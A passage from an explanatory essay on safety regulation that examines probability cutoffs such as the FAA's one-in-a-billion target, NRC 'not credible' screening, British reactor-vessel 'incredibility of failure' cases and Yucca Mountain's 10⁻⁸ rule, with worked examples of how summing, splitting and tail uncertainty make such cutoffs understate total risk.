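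The figure entered American guidance with the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) and has not changed since, although airline accidents are much rarer now than in the 1960s. Repeating the calculation with an overall accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would give 10⁻¹⁰ for each condition. The FAA keeps the old value because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, and it says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. The service record is good evidence for the FAA's methods as a whole, but those methods include several safeguards that do not depend on the number, so it is hard to know how much the number contributes.

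### The definitions in the 2024 rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote the American requirements and took effect on 26 September 2024. The regulations now define the main terms, at 14 CFR 25.4, and the general requirements for aircraft systems are at 14 CFR 25.1309. The numbers appear only in the circular, which does not have the force of law.

| Severity of the condition | Typical effects | How often it may occur | Frequency per flight hour |
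|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote: not in the life of each aircraft, but several times across a number of them | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
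| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity requires a failure condition to be about 100 times rarer, so the scale resembles Farmer's curve for reactor accidents. But Farmer's curve kept falling as releases grew, while the aviation scale stops at "catastrophic". The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so a failure that would kill two people has the same probability limit as one that would kill 400.

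For an aircraft type with a very large fleet, the verbal definition is stricter than the number. Suppose a manufacturer builds 2,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 100 million hours. A condition with a frequency of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in that fleet, so it seems fair to call it "not expected". If the manufacturer builds 10,000 aircraft, the chance rises to 39 per cent. The circular also lets applicants treat a result up to three times higher as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and at 3 × 10⁻⁹ the condition would have a 78 per cent chance of occurring in the larger fleet.

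The FAA intended the term even more strictly, to describe a condition so unlikely that nobody would expect it on any transport aircraft covered by the standard. But the agency certifies one aircraft type at a time, so in practice each applicant is responsible only for its own fleet.

### Calculating the average probability

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times analysts predict a condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Analysts normally calculate it using a typical flight of average length. They average the chance of the condition occurring on each flight over many flights, then divide by the average flight length in hours.

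A hypothetical hydraulic system has a main pump and a standby pump, and losing both would be catastrophic. The average flight lasts 2.5 hours and the main pump fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so the chance that it fails on a given flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The standby pump fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, but it normally sits idle, so nobody notices a failure until mechanics test it, which they do every 200 flight hours. The chance that it has already failed rises from zero just after a test to 2 × 10⁻⁴ just before the next, averaging 10⁻⁴.

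2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight

2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 2.5 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The design just meets the target. If mechanics tested the standby pump only every 2,000 hours, the result would be 10⁻⁸ and the design would miss the target.

Some failures matter only in one phase of a flight, such as landing. If analysts spread that risk over the whole flight, a long-haul aircraft would look safer just because it spends more hours cruising. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight would come to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on a ten-hour flight and meet the target. The FAA prevents this by having analysts divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the target.

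The calculation leaves out some important causes of accidents. It uses failure rates for parts that are past their early defects but not yet wearing out. Designers deal with wear separately, through inspections and replacement. The FAA also considers it unfeasible to quantify mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly. If a failure occurs 10⁻⁵ times per hour and is catastrophic unless the pilots respond correctly, and they get the response wrong once in 1,000 times, catastrophes actually occur 10⁻⁸ times per hour. That is ten times the target, but the calculation omits them because it assumes a correct response. The FAA expects specialists to check that assumption, with simulator or flight tests where necessary, but these checks do not change the calculated frequency.

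### How the target can work as a cutoff

One in a billion is an acceptance target. The designer has to identify each catastrophic condition, analyse it and show that it is rare enough. The designer has to know what a combination of failures would do to classify it as catastrophic, whereas a nuclear analyst can screen out an event without knowing its consequences.

Once the designer has shown that a combination of failures is extremely improbable, though, the aircraft does not have to survive it. The regulation on flight controls, 14 CFR 25.671(c), requires the aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any combination of failures "not shown to be extremely improbable". The FAA considers this functionally equivalent to the general requirement in 25.1309. If the invented aircraft would lose both pumps 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, its designer must add protection, perhaps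 a third pump, but if the rate is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the target requires no further protection.

The FAA's 1982 circular came closer to describing a cutoff than the current definition does. It defined extremely improbable events as so unlikely that they "need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgement required considering them. The current definition covers conditions that are not expected to occur, but it includes no instruction to disregard them.

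Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Designers previously had to show that the aircraft would remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight, although the FAA had accepted a reliability calculation from many of them as an equivalent. The 2024 rule formally allows designers to show instead that an unwanted deployment is extremely improbable, provided their analysis assumes that the aircraft would not survive one.

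Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that these were component failures or false warnings in which no reverser had deployed. In June 2023, after the comment period closed, a reverser deployed in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The manufacturer had shown that the MD-11 was controllable in some flight conditions and had relied on a reliability analysis for the others. The incident gives a reason to prefer an aircraft that can survive a deployment, since controllability still helps when the reliability estimate is wrong. It does not show that the reliability option fails, because the FAA had not approved the MD-11 under that option.

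Gulfstream asked the FAA to exclude extremely improbable combinations of failures from the rule on flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing or tail apart. Two trade associations added that this exclusion would reward companies for building more reliable systems. That is a real benefit, because designers who get no credit for reliability have less reason to invest in it. The FAA still refused. Designers must consider the failures listed in the rule, whatever their probability, if an aircraft depends on its flight controls to prevent flutter.

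### Safeguards that do not rest on the number

The single-failure rule is the oldest of these safeguards. Designers must assume that any single part or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely the failure is, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a single valve, even with evidence that it fails only once in a trillion hours. The rule protects passengers if that estimate is wrong, which matters because no manufacturer can fly enough test hours to confirm such a low failure rate.

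The rule has exceptions. Designers may exclude a failure as "not foreseeable" if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but the FAA does not let them use probability to show this. They also do not have to consider a single failure in combination with outside conditions that are extremely remote. This second exception reintroduces a frequency cutoff.

#### Common causes

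The calculation for the hydraulic pumps multiplied two probabilities, which is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one main-pump failure in 1,000 sends metal fragments through the pipes and wrecks the standby pump too. The aircraft would then lose both pumps in this way 10⁻⁸ times per hour, ten times the calculated figure. Designers have to look for such common causes, including fires, leaking fluids, shared power supplies and repeated design mistakes.

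The circular also treats failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. The designer of the hypothetical aircraft would therefore have to prevent the fragments from reaching the standby pump, and could not simply argue that they would rarely reach it. Separate regulations cover some common causes, including debris from a burst engine. Such debris disabled all three hydraulic systems of an airliner that crashed at Sioux City in 1989.

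#### Jammed controls

The FAA removed jammed flight controls from the probability requirements of 25.1309 because designers have no practical way to estimate how often jams occur. Designers must instead assume a jam and show that the aircraft can still land safely. The main exception is a jam just before touchdown. The FAA first proposed to exempt these jams if the designer showed that they were extremely improbable. The final rule instead requires the designer to minimise the risk as far as practical, which seems more honest than asking for a probability that nobody can estimate well.

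#### Hidden failures

Before 2024, a design could meet the "extremely improbable" target while leaving an aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods. If a hidden fault is present on one flight in ten and a second fault occurs 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the combined frequency is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA revised its rule partly because hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

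Designers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. Stricter requirements apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer must show that adding more protection is impractical, that the probability of the hidden failure being present is no more than one in 1,000, and that the other failure occurs no more than about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. A design that only just met both limits would have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which misses the one-in-a-billion target.

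In an example from the FAA's circular, one pair of failures has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per 2.5-hour flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, well within the target. It still fails the new test because mechanics check for the hidden fault only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach four in 1,000. Another pair is even rarer but fails because the second fault occurs 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, twice the limit.

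#### Evidence from service

A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the standard if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Applicants must also justify their assumptions and data. The FAA's guidance on that justification responds to a recommendation that American accident investigators made after battery failures on the Boeing 787. These requirements make the standard more reliable than the number alone would be, but they apply to each failure condition separately and do not limit how many an aircraft may have.

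### What happens with 1,000 conditions

If an aircraft has 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions and each just meets the target, the total frequency is:

1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That is ten times the limit the British officials set for all system failures. It equals their estimate for severe accidents from every cause, nine tenths of which they did not attribute to aircraft systems. The table shows what this would mean for the fleet of 2,000 aircraft flying 100 million hours.

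| Catastrophic conditions | Frequency of each per flight hour | Total per flight hour | Accidents expected in the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |

The third row uses the threefold tolerance in the circular. Even the first row is less strict than "one in a billion" sounds. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would average 3 × 10⁻⁴ catastrophic system failures a year, three times the core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ in American nuclear guidance.

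Real aircraft should do better than these totals, because many conditions will be much rarer than the target. If the frequencies of the 1,000 conditions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁹, they would average about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and add up to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, close to the original limit. An aircraft with ten times the assumed number of conditions could still be about as safe as the officials intended. However, extra protection adds weight and cost, so designers have a reason to stop once a condition meets the target, and the frequencies may cluster near 10⁻⁹.

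The number of conditions also depends on how analysts define them. If they treat "loss of pitch control" as one condition, all the fault combinations that cause it share a single allowance of 10⁻⁹. If they divide it into five conditions according to which controls fail, the total allowance becomes 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the same aircraft. Farmer's curve had the same weakness. The circular requires analysts to consider failures in combination and to assess the aircraft as a whole, which should partly address this problem, but it sets no limit on the total frequency.

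According to the FAA, its main purpose in assigning probabilities in 1982 was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit for each condition can't do that alone, because the permitted total rises whenever a designer adds another critical system. The original limit of 10⁻⁷ for all conditions together would prevent that rise. Officials in the 1960s thought adding up every hazard was too much work, but applicants today must already analyse most catastrophic conditions in detail. The sum would be incomplete, because some simple systems are approved on engineering judgement and have no calculated frequency, but the FAA could still use it to check whether a new design had used up the allowance for 100 conditions.

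## Rules that let analysts call an event incredible

American reactor licensing began with the idea of a maximum credible accident, and some safety rules still use "credible" or a similar word to decide which events an analysis must consider. One example is 10 CFR Part 70, which applies to American plants that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel. The owner must make any credible accident that could endanger a worker's life "highly unlikely", and any credible accident that could cause lesser but lasting harm "unlikely". If an accident is not credible, the owner need not provide safety equipment or procedures against it. According to NRC guidance, Part 70 does not define "credible" and leaves the definition to the applicant.

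### "Not credible" at fuel facilities

NRC's *NUREG-1520, Revision 2* (2015), a guide for the staff who review these applications, accepts any one of three reasons for calling an event not credible:

- A conservative estimate puts the frequency of an external event, such as an aircraft crash, below one in a million years.
- The accident would need a long chain of unlikely mistakes or other events, and nobody would have a motive for causing them.
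- A convincing argument from physical laws shows that the process cannot go wrong in this way, or is extremely unlikely to.

These give "incredible" three different meanings, and different evidence would overturn each one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Meaning | Example at a fuel plant | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | A chain reaction in natural uranium dissolved in ordinary water | Finding that enriched uranium can get into the tank, or an error in the physics |
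| Estimated to be rarer than a number | A large aircraft hits the building, at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year | New data or a better model, or a change such as a new flight path overhead |
| Nobody can imagine it happening | Workers bypass several safeguards and pour uranium solution into the wrong tank | One such case at any plant, or a plausible reason for workers to do it |

A physical argument is the strongest of these when its premises are true, because it holds no matter how long the plant runs. But the premises can be wrong, as when many experts thought that petrol vapour in the open air could not explode violently, until it did at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. The NRC's wording also weakens the physical test by accepting deviations that are "extremely unlikely" as well as impossible ones, so an analyst could rely on a judgement about frequency without giving a number.

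The test about motive depends most on the analyst's imagination, so the NRC restricts it. Analysts must consider a wide range of motives short of an intention to cause harm, and must allow for untrained workers who know nothing about safe procedures. They also cannot call a sequence incredible if it has ever happened at a fuel facility. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan used buckets to pour enriched uranium solution into a tank not designed for it. This started a chain reaction, and two of them died. The workers had departed from approved procedure several times, but their motive was only to finish the job faster.

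The NRC also warns against circular reasoning. Suppose a plant stores uranium solution in a tank so narrow that a chain reaction cannot start. An analyst declares a chain reaction incredible, so the owner does not list the tank's width as a safety item. Later, an engineer who sees no safety restriction replaces the tank with a wider one. To prevent this, the NRC does not let an applicant justify calling an event incredible by citing a plant feature that could credibly fail or that someone could change. The owner must list the feature as a safety item and maintain it. According to the guide, this typically means that only very rare external events can be called incredible.

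For those external events, the one-in-a-million cutoff in effect determines how much the owner has to document, not whether the owner has to add protection. The NRC's guideline for "highly unlikely" is a frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year for each event. A severe external event at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year is above the cutoff, and so credible, but it is already highly unlikely. The owner therefore needs no safety equipment against it and only has to show that the estimate is sound.

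The NRC derived its limit of 10⁻⁵ per year from a goal of less than one accidental chain reaction in the whole industry every 100 years. That goal allows 1,000 accident sequences at the limit across the industry, but a single plant's analysis may list hundreds. The NRC expects most of them to be much rarer than the limit, just as aircraft regulators rely on most failure conditions being rarer than one in a billion.

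### Incredibility of failure in British reactors

In a pressurised water reactor, a thick steel vessel holds the core and its cooling water. If the vessel burst, the emergency pumps might not keep the core covered, and fragments could damage the containment building. Designers have no practical way to protect the plant against this, so they argue that the vessel will not burst. At Sizewell B, Britain's first reactor of this type, engineers called the argument "incredibility of failure". ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) now mostly uses the term "highest reliability" for such components, and describes their safety cases as ones that "discount" gross failure.

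The ONR does not encourage these arguments. It says an owner should use one only when the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, or when the owner cannot show that they would be acceptable, and should not use one to save time on studying consequences. A British owner who discounts a vessel failure has to do much more work on the vessel, whereas ordinary screening reduces the work analysts do on an event.

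The ONR also limits how rare an owner can claim such a failure to be. It does not accept as plausible a rate much lower than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel-year, or much lower than 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year for a complete break at a pipe weld. Even these rates are usually too low to demonstrate from operating statistics.

The limits are hard to reconcile with the ONR's risk targets. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the targets run from an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ per year to an objective of 10⁻⁷. The ONR notes that a gross failure could release up to 100 times as much radioactivity as this target implies, and should then be 100 times rarer, which gives a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per year. A vessel with the lowest failure frequency the ONR finds plausible would meet the 10⁻⁷ limit but could still fail ten times as often as the 10⁻⁹ objective allows.

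#### The evidence that replaces protection

The owner has to show that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and that it could tolerate any defects that remain. At Sizewell B, engineers called the first part of the case "achievement of integrity" and the second "demonstration of integrity".

The first part depends on manufacture. The maker uses a proven type of steel, controls its composition and keeps welds as few and as short as practical. Laboratories test the strength and toughness of the steel and welds, and independent inspectors oversee the work. The ONR treats meeting an established design code as the minimum, and expects further measures where a failure would have severe consequences.

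Inspectors then search the metal for cracks, using more than one technique. They must first show that their equipment, procedure and staff can find defects of the size that matters under site conditions. This requirement, called inspection qualification, developed from the checks used at Sizewell B. Inspectors repeat the examinations during the vessel's life.

Fracture calculations connect the inspections to the strength of the vessel. Engineers work out the largest crack the steel could tolerate at the end of its life, using pessimistic values for toughness. They compare it with the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, after allowing for growth in service. The ONR accepts a ratio of at least two as a target:

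defect size margin = largest tolerable crack ÷ (detectable crack + growth)

In an invented example, the vessel could tolerate a crack 30 mm deep. Inspectors can find any crack deeper than 8 mm, and a crack of that size might grow by 4 mm, to 12 mm. The margin is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, which meets the target. If inspectors could find only cracks deeper than 14 mm, the margin would fall to 30 ÷ 18, or about 1.7. The owner would then have weaker reason to believe the vessel would not break, even though its strength had not changed.

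Radiation from the core makes steel more brittle, so the owner also keeps samples of the steel inside the reactor and tests them over the years. If the samples become brittle faster than expected, the engineers must recalculate how large a crack the steel can tolerate. The ONR wants enough overlap in this evidence that no single shortcoming could lead to a gross failure, though it does not expect every part to be perfect.

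#### Flaws in real vessels

Inspectors found defects caused by hydrogen in the steel of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2. The manufacturer should have reported these defects after its own inspections, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says nobody has explained why it did not. The Belgian regulator judged the defects tolerable and allowed both reactors to continue operating.

At Flamanville 3 in France, the problem was the composition of the steel. Tests on a forging made by the same method as the reactor vessel's head and bottom found about 0.30 per cent carbon in one region, above the permitted maximum of 0.22 per cent. Samples from that region absorbed an average of 52 joules before breaking, but the code required 80. Tests on the Flamanville parts found a similar pattern of carbon. The French regulator accepted the bottom subject to further inspection, and the head only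 until the owner could replace it.

In 1996, inspectors found more alarming cracks at Sizewell A, an older British station, in the shells of three of the four boilers attached to one reactor. The cracks were up to 25 mm deep in steel 57 mm thick, and one was 4.4 metres long. They had formed during manufacture, so they had been there since the station started up in 1966. The inspectors had first targeted the welds running along the boilers, where they thought cracks were more likely, but the extensive cracking was in the welds running around the boilers.

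None of these vessels burst, which supports the ONR's emphasis on tolerating defects. But in each case manufacturing controls failed to prevent a flaw, and inspections that could have detected the Belgian defects missed them. An owner can't multiply the failure rates of manufacture and inspection as if they were independent, since a careless manufacturer may also be careless about inspection.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, criticises risk studies that treat reactor vessels as fail-proof, and points out that embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, however, did not make that assumption and gave vessel rupture a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ per year. The closure shows that a vessel can lose the properties that justified discounting its failure, but it is not evidence that vessels fail often,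 because Yankee Rowe's vessel never burst.

Incredibility of failure does not quite match any of the three meanings in the table. A vessel can physically burst, engineers can easily imagine it, and the ONR does not accept a calculated frequency as proof that it will not happen. The claim depends on a set of measurements, so evidence against it can appear before an accident. A crack of unexpected size or an unusually brittle sample gives the owner a reason to repair the vessel or shut the reactor down.

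### How railways dropped the word

European railway engineers once had an "incredible" category based on much less evidence. The 1999 edition of EN 50126, a standard on railway reliability and safety, included an example risk matrix, a table that combines how often a hazard occurs with how severe it is. The lowest of its six frequency rows was "incredible", for hazards so unlikely that engineers could assume they might not occur. The matrix rated every risk in that row "negligible", even when the accident would be catastrophic. The standard did not give a number for deciding which hazards belonged there.

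CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), from the European electrical standards body, replaced that edition, and countries had until July 2020 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The lowest frequency category is now "highly improbable". An annex gives examples of quantifying the categories by time or distance travelled, but it is only informative, so railways can set their own values. According to DKE's *Railway applications*, from the German electrical standards commission, a 2024 amendment changed the standard's definitions section and replaced a different annex, so the frequency categories appear to be unchanged.

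European Union law also uses the term "highly improbable", which it defines as a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, its designers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the system meets this limit. At that rate, a railway running 1,000 such systems continuously would expect about one failure every 114 years, so a failure somewhere on the railway is hard to call incredible.

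The new name is an improvement because it makes clear that the event can happen. The American military's safety standard goes further by giving impossible events their own category. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) reproduces the scale, in which an "improbable" event has a probability below 10⁻⁶ and is "unlikely to occur, but possible", while an "eliminated" hazard is incapable of occurring. Replacing a flammable fluid with water eliminates a fire hazard, but showing that the fluid would leak only once in ten million years does not, although designers might once have called the fire incredible in either case. International nuclear guidance is less clear because it uses "practical elimination" both for accidents that are physically impossible and for those that designers are highly confident are extremely unlikely.

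### Waste disposal and chemical sites

Some rules avoid these ambiguities by giving a number. The American regulation for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, 10 CFR 63.342, excludes "very unlikely" events from the main safety assessment, defined as those with an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million per year. The assessment "shall not include" these events, so analysts cannot choose to keep them in.

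Regulators first wrote this cutoff as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which comes to the same annual rate. In 2004 a court struck down the 10,000-year limit on the period that the repository had to meet the safety standard, and regulators later extended the period to a million years. They kept the annual rate, so the chance that an excluded event could have over the whole period rose a hundredfold:

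10⁻⁸ × 10,000 = 1 in 10,000

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 1 in 100

A one per cent chance is not negligible by most standards. With the longer period, "very unlikely" covers events that are considerably more likely to happen before the period ends. The longer period also makes the assessment more demanding in other ways, and there are good reasons not to analyse ever rarer events over so long a time.

Whether volcanoes stayed in the repository's safety assessment depended on an uncertain estimate. The Department of Energy's 2008 licence application for the repository, which was never built, put the mean chance of molten rock reaching it at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per year, based on the judgements of a panel of volcanologists. That was just high enough to keep the event in the assessment. If the mean had been half as large, the rule would have required the department to leave volcanoes out. The experts' uncertainty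 ranged from below 10⁻⁹ to above 5 × 10⁻⁸, with the cutoff well inside that range. New evidence could have moved the estimate either way, and the department commissioned a new study after surveys suggested there were buried volcanoes nearby.

The Purple Book, Dutch guidance on chemical sites published in 1999, used the same cutoff of 10⁻⁸ per year for accidental releases. Analysts included a release only if it was at least that frequent and could expose people outside the site to at least a one per cent chance of death. They left out any release below the frequency cutoff, however many people it could kill. The Netherlands has since replaced the book with newer manuals.

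The Purple Book also supplied standard frequencies for common equipment. It put the sudden release of a pressure vessel's entire contents at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, 50 times the cutoff. Dutch analysts therefore had to model a burst vessel at a chemical plant, whereas a British reactor owner may discount one. They would have had to include the burst even at 10⁻⁸ per year, about the lowest rate the ONR finds plausible for a reactor vessel.

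For the best-protected refrigerated storage tanks, which have a second wall able to contain both liquid and vapour, the standard frequency of a sudden release was exactly 10⁻⁸. The cutoff excluded only frequencies below 10⁻⁸, so these releases stayed in the analysis. If the book's compilers had chosen 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead, analysts would have left out the worst accident at every such tank in the country, with no change in the tanks or the evidence about them.

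## What removing rare events does to the estimated risk

Analysts apply a cutoff to each event separately, but most safety decisions depend on the total risk. The hypothetical plant in the opening example has a reported core damage frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and its analysts drop every event rarer than 10⁻⁶ per year. They could apply that rule correctly every time and still report a total several times too low.

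### Adding and splitting

Suppose the analysts drop 200 independent events, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Every one of them passes the test with room to spare, but together they occur at

200 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴ per year

which is 100 times the cutoff. If 100 such plants ran for 60 years, the chance of any particular event on the list happening at one of them would be 0.3 per cent. The chance of at least one of the 200 happening would be 45 per cent.

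If each event led to core damage one time in 20, it would add 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or 1 per cent, to the plant's reported core damage frequency. An analyst could reasonably call that negligible for a single event. Together, all 200 events would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and the true frequency would be three times the reported one.

Real lists are unlikely to be this bad, for the same reason as with aircraft failure conditions. If the 200 frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶, the total would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, still 20 times the cutoff. Combinations of hazards make the problem worse because the 68 external hazards on the American industry's list form 2,278 pairs. If each pair caused core damage only 10⁻⁹ times a year, the level of the Swiss cutoff, the pairs together would contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, nearly as much as everything in the invented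 plant's analysis.

In the same way, a cutoff can remove a single event if the analysts split it into enough separate causes. Suppose water gets into the plant's pump room 4 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. This is four times the cutoff, so the event stays in the analysis. A hydrologist then finds eight equally likely causes, among them an ice jam, a dam failure upstream and a landslide into the river. Each cause has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, so the analysts drop all eight. If a flooded pump room leads to core damage one time in four, the reported risk is now too low by 10⁻⁶ per year, which is 40 per cent of the reported total.

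Splitting an event into more causes can remove it from the analysis, even if nobody intends to manipulate the result. If a flood with a total frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is split equally among four causes, each has a frequency of exactly 10⁻⁶ and stays in the analysis. With five causes, each falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the flood is left out entirely. A more careful study of the river can therefore lower the plant's estimated risk when the flood is just as likely as before.

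Fiely and colleagues divide meteorites into 17 size bands, only one of which, for objects 25 to 50 metres wide, exceeds the 10⁻⁸ cutoff for new designs. The other 16 add up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, slightly more than that one band. The paper correctly compares the sum of all the bands with the cutoff. An analyst who tested each band separately would have dropped more than half of the hazard, and with narrower bands could have dropped all of it.

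### Which estimate to compare with the cutoff

Analysts often describe the uncertainty in a frequency with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Consider an event with a median estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and a 95th percentile ten times higher, at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The spread of the distribution, σ, and its mean are then

σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2.66 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

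With a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, an analyst who uses the median drops the event and one who uses the mean keeps it. They agree on all the evidence, including a 69 per cent chance that the true frequency is below the cutoff. Most of the rules that the Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed do not specify which statistic to use, so either analyst could claim to be following them.

The gap between mean and median grows quickly as knowledge gets worse.

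| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Median at which the mean reaches 10⁻⁶ per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 | 8.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The mean is the right choice for estimating total risk. If a regulator had 1,000 independent estimates like the one above, the medians would add up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, but the expected number of events would be the sum of the means, 1.3 × 10⁻³ per year. The expected number is higher because the few hazards that turned out to be much more frequent than their medians would raise the total by more than the others would lower it.

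The mean also has a weakness. It depends heavily on the top of the distribution, where there is least evidence. In the last row of the table, half of the mean comes from the highest 0.25% of possible values. An analyst who excluded those values as implausible would halve the mean. So a mean just below the cutoff is a poor reason to drop an event when the spread is this wide.

Using means throughout a calculation can still underestimate the risk. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and each has a mean failure probability of 10⁻³ with the same tenfold uncertainty as before. Multiplying the means gives 10⁻⁶. But the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same data, so if one is too low, the other is too. The mean of the product is therefore the squared mean multiplied by e^(σ²), which is 7 × 10⁻⁶. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is meant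 to help analysts identify cases where single-number estimates are unsuitable for reasons like this.

### When the largest events do most of the harm

The examples so far count events or cases of core damage. Counting deaths instead can change the result, because the events a cutoff removes may be the ones that would kill the most people.

Imagine a hazard that can kill anywhere from one person to a million. Events that kill more than 10,000 people happen less than once in a million years, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year removes them. How much of the expected harm goes with them depends on how quickly frequency falls as the number of deaths, N, rises. If the exceedance frequency falls as 1/N, events ten times as deadly are ten times rarer, and each tenfold range of deaths contributes equally to the expected total. The cutoff removes two of the six ranges:

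share removed = ln(10⁶ ÷ 10⁴) ÷ ln(10⁶) = 4.6 ÷ 13.8 = one third

If the exceedance frequency falls only as 1/√N, events ten times as deadly are about three times rarer, so each range contributes about three times as much as the one below it:

share removed = (√10⁶ − √10⁴) ÷ (√10⁶ − 1) = 900 ÷ 999 = 90 per cent

The table adds a steeper curve with the slope that Farmer chose for reactor accidents.

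| Deaths per event | Share of expected deaths if frequency falls as 1/N¹·⁵ | As 1/N | As 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 68% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10 to 100 | 22% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 7% | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2% | 17% | 7% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.7% | 17% | 22% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 17% | 68% |
| **Removed by the cutoff** | **0.9%** | **33%** | **90%** |

With the steepest curve, the cutoff is harmless. With the flattest, the analysis would report about 0.01 expected deaths a year when the true figure is 0.1. An analyst who knows only the cutoff cannot tell which case applies, because the removed events are equally rare in all of them. Telling the cases apart requires measuring the curve's tail, which describes the largest events, and for hazards such as nuclear accidents there are few large events to measure.

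The result also depends on where the curve stops. If the worst possible event killed 100 million people instead of a million, the cutoff would remove half of the expected deaths in the 1/N case and 99 per cent in the 1/√N case. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests looking for physical limits, such as how much rain the atmosphere can deliver. That works for some hazards. For many others, such as tsunamis caused by asteroids, a European project in the agency's survey found that no physical limit applies and analysts have to set the maximum with another frequency cutoff, perhaps 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per year.

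Cutting off a tail can also make a very bad total seem much less likely than it is. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the sum of many independent quantities with the same distribution. As an invented example, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plants with an average loss of $1 million each per year, and wants to know the chance that total losses in a year exceed $2 billion, twice the expected amount. If losses are heavy-tailed, the most likely way to reach that total is for one plant to lose about $1 billion while the others have an ordinary year. If the insurer's model allows no loss above $100 million, because no plant has yet had one, it excludes that possibility and gives a probability that is far too low.

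Huang and colleagues prove that when the limit is too low, the relative error approaches 100 per cent as the number of components grows. Their theorem covers tails that fall more steeply than 1/N², which are much thinner than those in the 1/N and 1/√N examples. For light-tailed losses, the total doubles mainly because many plants do somewhat worse than average, so the model can omit extreme losses with little error. The limit then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of plants. They also find that for heavy-tailed losses, a limit is safe if it grows faster than the number of plants.

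### Errors in the argument itself

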